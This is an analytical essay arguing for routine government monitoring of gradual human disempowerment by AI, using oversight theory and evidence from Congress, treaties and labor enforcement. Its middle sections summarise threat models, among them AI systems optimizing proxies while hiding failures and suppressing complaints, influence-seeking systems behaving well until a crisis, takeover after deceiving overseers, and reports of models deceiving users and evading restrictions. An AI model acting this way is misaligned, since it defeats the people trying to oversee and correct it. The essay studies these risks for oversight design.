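# Police-patrol monitoring for gradual loss of control to AI

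## Two kinds of oversight, and what gradual loss of control means

In police-patrol oversight, the overseer routinely examines a sample of somebody's work, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rules and channels through which affected people can complain, and acts when they do. Both terms were coined in American political science to describe how Congress oversees federal agencies. They apply to almost any arrangement in which one party hands work to another and cannot see everything the other does.

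Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that people's ability to steer their economies, states and culture may decline slowly as companies, governments and households hand more work and more decisions to AI systems. Alarms seem badly suited to this danger because there may be no takeover and no single event for anyone to report. If few people would complain about such a loss, a government that waits for complaints may learn of it too late. The argument for patrols is that governments should therefore look for the loss routinely.

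### Patrols and alarms

The distinction comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, still opens its account of oversight strategy with the paper's definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, "with the aim of detecting and remedying any violations of legislative goals", which also discourages violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures and informal practices that let citizens and organized groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of straying from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

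A professor who leaves grading to a teaching assistant can use either kind of oversight. The professor can regrade ten exams every week, which is a patrol, or tell students to come by if a grade looks wrong, which is an alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, use the complaining students to point out a weakness of alarms: students protest an unexpectedly low grade but not an unexpectedly high one, so a professor who relies on complaints won't hear about lax grading. The weekly sample would reveal both harsh and lax grading, but it would take an afternoon.

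In Congress, the annual budget hearings of the appropriations subcommittees are an example of patrol oversight. Members use them to question agency leaders about performance and plans, whether or not there is a scandal. The Congressional Research Service gives the events of 2014 as an example of alarm oversight. News broke that veterans had died while on waiting lists for care at some government hospitals, and Congress investigated and legislated. Even this textbook example involved some patrol oversight, because the waiting lists were reported both by journalists and by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose job is to audit the department.

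Political scientists had been calling oversight "Congress's neglected function", a 1968 phrase that McGrath (2012) recalls in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators had neglected only one kind of oversight, the patrol, and had good reasons for preferring the other.

The plainest reason legislators prefer alarms is that patrols take up the time of members and staff. Cameron and Gordon note that an alarm requires little or nothing from the boss, because the complainants find the problem. Legislators also get more credit for answering alarms. One who fixes a problem for someone who complained has a grateful constituent, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe that committees often answer alarms to look good to interest groups and voters. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), the political scientist Morris Fiorina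 argued in the 1980s that routine oversight takes effort but wins members few votes. Finally, a patrol samples everything an agency does, so much of what it finds will matter to no voter in particular, and it may miss the violations that do. Alarms bring up cases that someone cared enough to complain about. They also help where a statute is vague, since it can be hard to tell that an agency has strayed from the law's purpose until someone claims to have been harmed.

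Only the cost argument would fully apply to an overseer who did not have to win elections. The other two explain why alarms suit legislators, but they don't show that alarms catch the most important problems. A harm that no voter complains about gets little attention under such a system, and on this theory legislators are rational to neglect it.

### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

People who raise alarms have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that they are by definition the groups a decision affects, so their reports are not always credible. In regulation, these groups are typically the winners and losers, and their preferences are more extreme than those of Congress or the agency.

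Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, worked out when an overseer can learn from such people anyway. They start from three ways a legislator can find out what an agency is doing. She can look for herself, which takes time and gives up part of the benefit of delegating. She can ask the agency, which knows the answer but may not want to give it. She can also listen to an informed third party, who may mislead her. Lupia and McCubbins count the first as a police patrol and the other two as fire alarms.

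Their model is a short game. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1. An agency has proposed a policy, *o*, to replace the status quo, *sq*. The legislature has a favorite point on the line and wants whichever of the two policies lies closer to it, but it does not know where *o* is. The alarm-raiser knows, and has a favorite point too. The play then runs as follows:

- The alarm-raiser tells the legislature that *o* is better for it than *sq*, or that it is worse. Either message may be a lie.
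- With probability *v*, an outside verifier reveals where *o* really is. An alarm-raiser caught lying pays a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*.
- The legislature may pay a fixed cost to inspect the proposal itself, and then accepts or rejects it.

A made-up example shows how a penalty for lying can give the legislature information. Suppose the status quo is at 0.5, the legislature's favorite point is 0.2 and the alarm-raiser's is 1. The penalty is 0.4, the chance of exposure is one half, and inspection isn't worth the effort. The alarm-raiser would like to pass off a high proposal as "better" for the legislature. The lie succeeds only in the half of cases where nobody exposes it, and the average penalty is 0.2, so lying is worthwhile only if the proposal is more than 0.4 above the status quo. A legislature that hears "better" can therefore rule out every proposal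 between 0.5 and 0.9, though it still cannot be sure that the alarm-raiser is honest.

Lupia and McCubbins derive four conditions that help an overseer learn from an alarm: a penalty for lying, an observable action for which an informed party gives something up, similar preferences between the overseer and whoever raises the alarm, and some chance of verification. Apart from extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are absent, the overseer learns nothing. Rivalry can provide verification, because a group is careful about what it claims when an opponent would enjoy exposing a false report. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed interests.

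Lupia and McCubbins are optimistic about Congress, which they think often creates these conditions. But in their model, when patrols require too many resources and none of the conditions holds, delegating authority amounts to giving it up, because the overseer cannot tell good conduct from bad. Their analysis also assumes that somebody knows what is going on and sends a message about it. They ask whether the overseer should believe an alarm, but the argument about AI depends on the separate question of whether anyone is in a position to raise one.

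### How much Congress patrols

Congress does a great deal of oversight that no complaint prompted. *Congressional Administration* (Beermann, 2006) surveyed the methods, from conditions attached to spending bills to direct contact between members and agencies, and concluded that the volume of this activity contradicts the theory's prediction that Congress would rely mainly on alarms. Some of this oversight has a basis in statute. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 directed committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies they oversee, and many laws require agencies to report to Congress at fixed intervals. Since 1990 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has kept a list of government operations at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement, which it typically updates every two years.

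Scholars may have underrated this activity because they mostly counted hearings. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, compared hearings with two less visible techniques, evaluations by outside bodies and reviews by committee staff, in one House and one Senate committee from 1999 to 2021. They found that oversight happens much more often, and in more ways, than earlier work had assumed. One of their cases involved both an alarm and patrols. In 2019 the news site ProPublica raised the alarm by exposing a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. A House committee investigated for two years without holding a hearing. Its staff read the posts and emails and drew on reports by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whose regular work is inspection.

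McGrath studied 40 standing committees between 1947 and 2006 and found evidence that committees hold more oversight hearings, a form of police patrol, when they disagree with an agency about policy and have the expertise to investigate it with few resources. When a committee regards the agency as an ally, or when hearings take too many resources, small changes in either factor should not affect how many it holds. The 1984 theory therefore still holds as an account of incentives, but is less accurate as a description of everything Congress does.

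### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger that patrols are supposed to detect. Its argument rests on six claims.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large systems such as economies and governments now broadly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. They identify two things that keep these systems serving people. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. Even a harmful belief or custom needs people to carry it, which limits the harm it can do before it dies out along with them.

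Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they benefit from doing so, and the customer can pay for it mainly because the customer also does useful work. They cite figures showing that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US output and that labor's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Human wants and human work therefore drive most demand and supply.

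The third claim is that if AI takes over the work and the thinking, both supports weaken. Workers whom a firm can replace have little bargaining power, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The fourth is that where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The fifth is that the systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to use the state to protect human work. The last is that if the economy, the state and culture all drift this way, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an existential catastrophe, possibly ending in human extinction.

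Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone wanting it. Firms that insist on close human review lose business to firms that do not, and as a task becomes a candidate for automation, people stop training for it, which makes automation more likely. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run activity has outbid them.

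The figures describe how much the economy has depended on people so far. The decline is a forecast that assumes AI will come to outcompete people at almost everything. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

An earlier version of the idea came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* described two ways things might go wrong. In the first, AI systems optimize proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A city that wants to be safe can measure complaints about crime and how secure residents report feeling. A powerful optimizer may first improve those numbers by making the city safer, and later by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Each institution's numbers look good while people lose control over society's direction. In the second, training happens to produce systems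 that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to behave well while doing so wins it more responsibility, so it spreads through the economy without trouble until a shock, perhaps a war or cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover.

Kulveit and colleagues' account is closer to the first of these stories. It does not assume that AI systems coordinate to seek power, and they stress that control could be lost even if each system did what its designers intend.

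### How it differs from takeover and from ordinary automation

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reviewed how writing on AI uses "loss of control" and found that it typically refers to takeover by capable AI systems with the wrong goals. In a takeover, an AI acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving its overseers for some time. Unlike a takeover, gradual loss of control may have no culprit or even a rough date, since every system involved may be doing what its owner asked.

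Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which covers both cases. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from getting what they want. Control can also vary in degree, in who has it, and in the level at which they have it. For example, a town may no longer control how an algorithm routes traffic but still decide whether to build the road. The boundary between gradual loss of control and takeover is still not sharp, and Christiano's second story is a borderline case because it starts slowly and ends in a sudden break.

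Ordinary automation is narrower in scope than gradual loss of control. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving, washing and arithmetic, while people decided what the machines should do and moved on to work they could not do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may take over that judgment as well, leaving people little to move on to. A bank that replaces its tellers with software has automated a task, but people still run the bank, regulate it and decide whether to keep their money there. If AI systems also came to approve the loans, draft and check the regulator's reviews and choose banks on customers' behalf, people would have fewer ways to influence what the bank does. Any one of those steps could look like ordinary automation to the people taking it, so the difference is hard to see from inside a single firm.

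### The argument for patrols

The theory of oversight has to be extended to cover this danger. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind a legislature overseeing an agency that might violate a law. Here the overseer is a government, which has to watch the companies that build AI, the organizations that use it and its own departments, among others. There may be no violation to find. A patrol would look for changes in human influence, meaning the degree to which what people want changes what an institution does, and in delegation, meaning the handing of tasks or decisions to AI systems, with or without human review.

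The argument that governments need such patrols has six premises. If the first is false, alarms would be enough. If the second, third or fourth is false, patrols would find nothing useful or lead to nothing. The last two concern whether patrols are worth the resources they require and whether anyone should trust the results.

1. **Few timely complaints will come.** People who are losing influence gradually will mostly not complain, or will do so only when it has become hard to reverse the loss.
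2. **Inspection finds what complaints miss.** Routine examination of a sample turns up problems that affected people do not report.
3. **Something measurable tracks human influence.** At least one indicator, a quantity that an overseer can measure repeatedly, moves when human influence or delegation to AI changes. Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers develop such measures.
4. **States can get the information and act on it.** Governments have, or could acquire, the legal powers, the skilled staff and the political will to collect what they need and to respond to what they find.
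5. **Monitoring costs less than delay.** The burden on companies and public budgets is smaller than the expected harm from noticing the loss later.
6. **Monitors stay independent enough.** Neither the companies under inspection nor the politicians in charge of the inspectors can steer the monitoring away from its public purpose.

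## Why gradual loss of control may produce few complaints

People already complain about AI, often loudly, so the premise that few timely complaints will come must be limited to complaints about lost influence over institutions. Timely complaints are those made while people can still reverse the loss.

### From a loss to an alarm

Before an alarm reaches an overseer, somebody has to notice a loss, trace it to a cause, decide that complaining is worth the effort, find a channel and get a hearing. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a work in the sociology of law, divides the early part of this sequence into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they come to see an experience as harmful, blame when they hold somebody responsible and think something could be done about it, and claim when they ask that party for a remedy. Only a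 small fraction of injuries become disputes. Most of the others drop out early because people don't see the injury, blame nobody for it, or grumble to friends without approaching whoever is responsible.

In one of their examples, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to assume they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they began to see this as a problem.

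A hypothetical city buys one AI system to advise its benefits office and another to draft its budget. Officials still sign every decision and the council still votes. In the first year, caseworkers overrule one recommendation in ten and the council rewrites much of the draft budget. Six years later, caseworkers overrule one in 500 and the council passes the draft almost unchanged. The officials who could build a budget without the system have retired. In this example, caseworkers overrule fewer recommendations because they have stopped checking them, not because the system has improved. Residents' votes and comments at public meetings now have little effect on what the city does.

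If the city wrongly stops a woman's rent support, she will notice at once. Her neighbor, whose payments still arrive on time, has lost just as much influence over the city, but nothing in the neighbor's life reveals the loss, and services may even have improved. A resident who senses that officials have stopped listening can blame the mayor, a tight budget or ordinary indifference. The company that sold the system, the caseworkers who stopped checking and the council that stopped amending all contributed without breaking a rule.

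The woman can use the benefits office's form to appeal her refused claim, but no office has a form for reporting that the council no longer decides anything. If she appeals, an official may restore her payment without changing the arrangement that produced the mistake. Her complaint gets through because it concerns a specific decision that hurt her. A complaint about lost influence could fail at any of the five steps.

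### When victims can act as monitors

Treaties pose a similar problem, because someone has to detect violations. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asked why some treaties rely on inspectors to do this while others rely on the injured parties. Victims can detect a violation with little effort if they notice its effects and can tell who caused them. An exporter shut out of a foreign market usually knows about the harm and who is responsible. People harmed by a thinning ozone layer may not know they have been harmed. Fishing crews can see that their catch is shrinking, but they can't see whose boats took the fish.

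Dai adds a second consideration, whether governments want to protect the victims at all. Together the two produce four arrangements.

| | Victims can easily detect violations | Victims cannot easily detect violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect the victims** | Victims detect violations and their governments raise them, as in world trade rules | A treaty organization inspects, as under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty |
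| **Governments do not want to protect the victims** | Victims and campaign groups gather and publicize the evidence, as in human rights treaties | Campaign groups do the detecting and the publicizing, as in many environmental treaties |

The imaginary city belongs in the right-hand column, since most residents can see neither the effect nor its source. Dai's reasoning therefore supports the premise that victims will be poor monitors of gradual loss of control. It gives less support to the idea that governments will step in, because the city's government is itself handing over the decisions and may not want to find out how far this has gone. In that case, Dai's theory implies that monitoring will fall to campaign groups.

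Dai chose to illustrate the theory with several well-known treaties rather than study fewer in depth. The theory is meant to explain which monitoring arrangements governments find worth paying for, and Dai does not claim that those arrangements catch the most violations.

### Why a large loss can be nobody's business

Suppose that a change in how AI systems set fees takes $20 a year from each of ten million people, or $200 million a year in total. Complaining takes one person a day, which she values at $150, and has one chance in 10,000 of getting the change reversed. On average, her complaint is worth $20,000 a year to the ten million people as a group, but only a fifth of a cent a year to her. If she cares only about her own money, she won't complain, and neither will the other 9,999,999. A company that receives the whole $200 million could spend $5 million on lobbying to keep the change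 and still have $195 million left that year.

This is the logic of collective action, a theory Olson first published in 1965 and restated in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008). He explains that the benefits go to everyone in the group, including those who did nothing. Someone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit of what she does in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Olson predicts that many large groups will never organize, and gives consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed as examples.

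Groups can overcome the collective action problem if they are small, or if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalize those who don't. A union can make membership a condition of the job. Some farm organizations take their dues out of the rebates farmers get from cooperatives. People who already have a secure position can set up such incentives more easily. The unemployed can't make membership a condition of employment, and they have no workplace to picket.

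When AI replaces workers, they lose some of their means of complaining along with their jobs. Doctors and lawyers can keep protesting longer because their associations are old and well organized. A government that relied on complaints would therefore hear more about the professions than about temporary office staff, regardless of which group had lost more.

Taken literally, Olson's theory predicts too little collective action. The political scientist Ostrom recalls that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", yet people do vote, sign petitions and turn up at meetings. Dai gives several reasons why victims speak up anyway. Complaints from a small share of them may be enough to get a government involved. A complainant may win compensation of her own, and campaign groups attract members and money by exposing violations. But these reasons apply better to the woman with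 the stopped payment than to someone worried about the council. She gets her rent support back if she wins, whereas a resident who shows that the council has stopped deciding gets only what the neighbors also get. The resident also has no $20 charge on a bill to prompt a complaint.

### An area of policy with few alarm-raisers

Few outsiders are in a position to raise an alarm about American intelligence agencies, for example. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, nearly all of whom thought oversight was bad and getting worse. Zegart also compared fifteen congressional committees in five of the years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees held the fewest hearings in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held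 23, compared with 77 for Energy and Commerce and 104 for Foreign Affairs.

Zegart partly attributes weak congressional oversight of intelligence to legislators' incentives. Voters pay little attention to intelligence, and few groups lobby on it. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any sort. The people who care about intelligence live all over the country, so no legislator has many of them as constituents. Iowa, by contrast, has enough farmers that its senators have to learn about farming, and farmers' organizations give them the information free. A 1996 House committee report, which Zegart quotes, concluded that intelligence "has no natural advocates in the public at large". In an interview with Farrell, Zegart added that Congress can turn to think tanks and interest groups for what it doesn't know about other subjects, but secrecy denies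 it that help when it oversees intelligence.

The number of hearings is a rough measure of oversight quality. Anderson (2011), reviewing Zegart's *Eyes on Spies*, notes that bad oversight can also involve plenty of hearings and bills, though he accepts that good oversight needs some minimum of attention. Alarms about intelligence agencies are also sometimes raised. An E-International Relations essay describes four major episodes in which Congress took an interest and then lost it, beginning in the 1970s with the exposure of illegal CIA wiretapping and mail opening inside the United States. These alarms followed scandals, covert operations and an attack, all events that a journalist could describe. A slow loss of influence to AI may not produce such an event.

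Gradual loss of control resembles intelligence work in that the people it affects are scattered and form no obvious constituency. It is less secret, since anyone can use a chatbot and many public bodies have to answer requests for records, although companies keep much of what they know about AI use to themselves. The comparison therefore only partly supports the premise that gradual loss of control may produce few complaints. It also gives people who favor patrols a reason for caution, because Congress did not make up for the shortage of alarms about intelligence by patrolling more. Few voters took an interest in intelligence, so there were few alarms and legislators had little reason to inspect.

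Complaints that do arrive compete for the attention of a small congressional staff. Kamarck, of the Brookings Institution, counted 7,203 people in the personal offices of members of Congress in 2016, compared with about 2.7 million civilian federal employees and nearly 1.5 million military personnel. Many of these congressional staff work in district offices, helping individual constituents with their problems. They are better placed to chase up a missing payment than to ask whether an agency's staff still make its decisions.

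Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that visible crises will draw attention away from slow losses, because each crisis uses up money and analysts that a government would need to think further ahead. The paper's estimates of how long this would take come from a simulation, so they illustrate the argument rather than test it. But the veterans' scandal of 2014 shows that governments can overlook a slow problem even after someone has reported it. According to Kamarck, the Government Accountability Office had reported serious scheduling problems and backlogs at the Veterans Health Administration in March 2013. Congress passed a law in response only after veterans' deaths had made the news.

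### What users' ratings reveal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on whether people object when an AI system leads them astray. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user let the AI make moral judgments for them or make decisions that ought to express their own values.

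One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health. The rate was below 1 percent for conversations about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

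Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and this was true for false beliefs, moral judgments and decisions.

The researchers also looked for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Approval was again above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on judgments that were not theirs. Users in the latter group often expressed regret. Some, for instance, had sent a message the AI drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me".

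A thumbs-down button is a small-scale fire alarm, and a classifier that reads a sample of conversations regardless of their ratings is a small-scale patrol. The button would have been a poor way to find these conversations. The pattern also fits Felstiner and colleagues' account of naming, since the users who disapproved were mostly those who had realized something was wrong.

The ratings can't support much more than that. They come only from users who chose to give them, cover one company's product, and apply to whole conversations. They also don't show how the same user would have rated a different answer. Some of the approval may have been deserved, because, as Sharma and colleagues accept, a person can defer to a good adviser without losing anything.

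Generalizing from users to society is harder still. Sharma and colleagues measured whether single conversations might distort what a person believes, values or does. Gradual loss of control concerns what institutions still let people change, and they note that it could happen with or without such distortion. Every resident of the imaginary city could have excellent conversations with a chatbot while the council's votes stopped mattering. The study supports the claim that contented users won't report a problem, but it provides no evidence about unions, newspapers or opposition parties, which employ people to notice things that their members and readers miss.

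### Repairing the alarms

Those organizations are the basis of a serious objection to the premise that complaints will be few. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Artists have sued over the copying of their work, and parents have sued over what chatbots said to their children. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that researchers have documented AI models trying to deceive users and evade restrictions. None of these people needed a theory of human influence to object. Job losses are also an early step in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a government that took complaints about jobs seriously might learn of the larger danger in time.

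Outside complainants may also be better informants than the organizations they complain about. Ma argues that when international organizations monitor labor standards, third parties tend to supply more accurate information than governments reporting on themselves, because nobody will listen to them next time if they exaggerate. On this view, it makes sense to strengthen weak alarms, which would not require the government to look into everyone's use of AI.

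Public money could solve much of Olson's problem. Many American states already pay consumer advocates to argue for households when a utility wants to raise its rates, a situation almost identical to the $20 loss. A city could similarly pay an advocate for benefit claimants. Lawsuits could also become easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to help people harmed by AI systems sue the developers.

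Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms such as better access to courts mainly help people who have already recognized an injury and found someone to blame. An advocate or a lawyer would greatly help the woman whose payment stopped but do little for the neighbor who has noticed nothing.

Whistleblowers could help with losses of control that the public can't see, because they work inside the organizations involved. American law does not yet protect them well. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve legal conduct. In 2024, one OpenAI researcher put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press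 coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

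Better laws would make it safer for insiders to reveal what they know, but with gradual loss of control, there may be no insider who knows it is happening. A caseworker in the imaginary city can tell that she has stopped overruling the system. She is unlikely to know that caseworkers in 200 other cities have stopped too, and she may well think that the system is usually right. Nobody has hidden anything or ordered her to stop. A law that covered legal risks as well as illegal acts would protect her if she spoke, but it would not give her a reason to speak.

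Even loud and accurate complaints can lead to the wrong remedy. If displaced workers protest, a government may respond with retraining or a monthly payment. That could be good policy, and it would probably quiet the protests, but it would not restore the bargaining power the workers had when employers needed them. This loss of power, the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, would continue even as complaints fell.

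Strengthened alarms would probably still work well for refused benefits, lost jobs, copied artwork and harm to children, which hurt identifiable people who know whom to blame. They would be weakest where people are content, where each person loses only a little, or where someone would have to compare many institutions to see the loss.

A well-funded advocate could look for losses like these, for example by collecting annual figures on how often caseworkers in a sample of cities overrule their AI systems. A pollster could ask a random sample of residents whether voting or attending a meeting still changes anything. Both would be patrols, though, since neither waits for a complaint. The advocate would also need the cities' records, and a city that had stopped checking its AI system might not have kept any.

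## What other fields show about inspections and complaints

The second premise of the argument for patrols is that inspection finds what complaints miss. Testing this requires a third source of information, because complaints and inspectors' findings don't reveal what both have missed. Some researchers got one by digging up roads, surveying workers or comparing patients' medical records. Their results mostly support the premise, but in some cases complaints did better than inspections, or extra inspections did little good.

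### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a field experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java. In 2003, each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Olken randomly varied who would check how officials spent the money.

In some villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely audit the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. These audits were a form of police patrol. In other villages, Olken's team used a method closer to a fire alarm and sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the public meetings where officials had to account for their spending. Some villages also received an anonymous comment form with each invitation, and a team member read a summary of the comments aloud at the meeting.

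Engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much material the roads contained, and the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages to estimate how much money was missing. Some sand blows off trucks even without theft, so Olken built four short test roads to measure normal losses. After adjusting for these losses, about 24 percent of reported spending was unaccounted for.

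On the main road items, 27.7 percent of spending was missing in villages without a promised audit and 19.2 percent in villages with one. The table gives each effect in percentage points, as a range across three analyses of the data. Olken could not distinguish the effects marked with an asterisk from zero.

| | Missing spending on the whole road | Materials | Unskilled labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain audit** | 5 to 9 lower | 3 to 8 lower* | 4 to 9 lower* |
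| **Invitations to meetings** | 2 to 3 lower* | about 1 higher* | 14 to 22 lower |

The audits worked better overall, but the invitations seem to have worked better against wage theft. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work for nothing and then billing the project for their wages. A worker who discovered this at a meeting could demand the money. Stolen gravel, by contrast, cost everyone in the village a little, and materials made up most of the budget.

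Olken suspects that residents had enough information about materials to complain but lacked a reason to, which would fit Olson's theory of collective action. His evidence is thin, because residents' suspicions of corruption correlated with inflated prices for materials but not with inflated quantities, which accounted for nearly all the missing money. Residents may not have known how much gravel was under the surface.

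The comment forms reduced missing spending only when they bypassed the village government. Forms distributed by schools cut it by 5 to 9 points, about as much as an audit did. When neighborhood heads handed out the forms, missing spending did not fall, and the comments were more favorable. A well-protected channel for complaints may do as well as an inspection, at least where people can see that something is wrong.

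The audits worked mainly by deterring theft. The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that auditors had also visited during construction did no better than those that had only been warned. Auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of villages, but usually a procedural one, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt. Still, missing spending was 5.5 points lower where the auditors' score for administration was one standard deviation better. Their score for the road's physical quality had no such relationship with missing spending.

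Officials also seem to have adapted to the audits. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not whom the project hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. The average for all households was 30 percent. Olken interprets this as a switch to another form of corruption, but does not consider the evidence definitive.

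The experiment covered one round of construction, and Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors they saw repeatedly. Much of the audits' effect also depended on the public. Prosecutions were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud to the village, and the effect was largest where the village head faced an election within two years.

### Violations at work

Few American workers who suffer a violation of labor law tell the government. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) surveyed workers in shops and restaurants and found that 38 percent had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5 percent complained to anyone, mostly managers, and 1.4 percent reported it to a state or federal agency. Among 1,000 workers, that would mean 380 with a violation, about 100 who complained and five who told the government.

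Weil and colleagues link this gap to fear of retaliation. Union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government, but unionized workplaces may differ from others in other ways. The survey covers only two low-paid industries.

A low rate of complaints would matter less if the complaints came from the worst workplaces. Weil and Pyles examined this in 2005 by comparing how often workers in different industries complained with how often employers there broke two federal laws, one on wages and hours and one on safety and health. A companion paper, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, reports that differences in compliance explained only a small part of the differences in complaints. An agency that relies on complaints may therefore send its inspectors to the wrong industries. These comparisons between industries cannot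 show whether complaints within an industry come from its worst firms.

Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, reported more encouraging evidence on safety. They compared industries county by county and found that complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) were on average more common where serious injuries had been more common the year before. This is compatible with Weil and Pyles's findings, because complaints can be somewhat more common at dangerous workplaces even if most of the variation in complaints has other causes.

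The pattern reversed as the Hispanic share of a workforce rose, with injuries rising and complaints falling. Grittner and Johnson then studied Secure Communities, a program that spread across American counties between 2008 and 2013 and raised the risk of deportation for people whom local police arrested. They estimate that the program cut complaints by at least 18 percent and raised injuries by at least 16 percent in an entirely Hispanic workforce compared with one that had no Hispanic workers. Safety violations rose too, which suggests that employers took less care once they expected fewer complaints. At unionized workplaces, neither complaints nor injuries changed.

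The possibility of a complaint makes employers more careful, so a count of detected violations understates the value of complaints. Inspections could not easily replace the threat of a complaint, because OSHA inspected fewer than one percent of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016.

Investigators who follow up a complaint are also more likely to find something. From 2003 to 2008, the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal minimum wage and overtime law, found no pay or record-keeping violation in 21 percent of complaint cases, compared with 31 percent of the cases it started itself. Before a complaint case begins, a worker has noticed a problem and the agency's staff have judged it worth a visit. But when investigators did find unpaid wages between 1998 and 2008, the cases they had started themselves involved about $4,600 more on average, even excluding the small disputes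 that staff settled by phone.

The best evidence that routine inspection protects workers comes from California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. As Levine (2012) told Congress, the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

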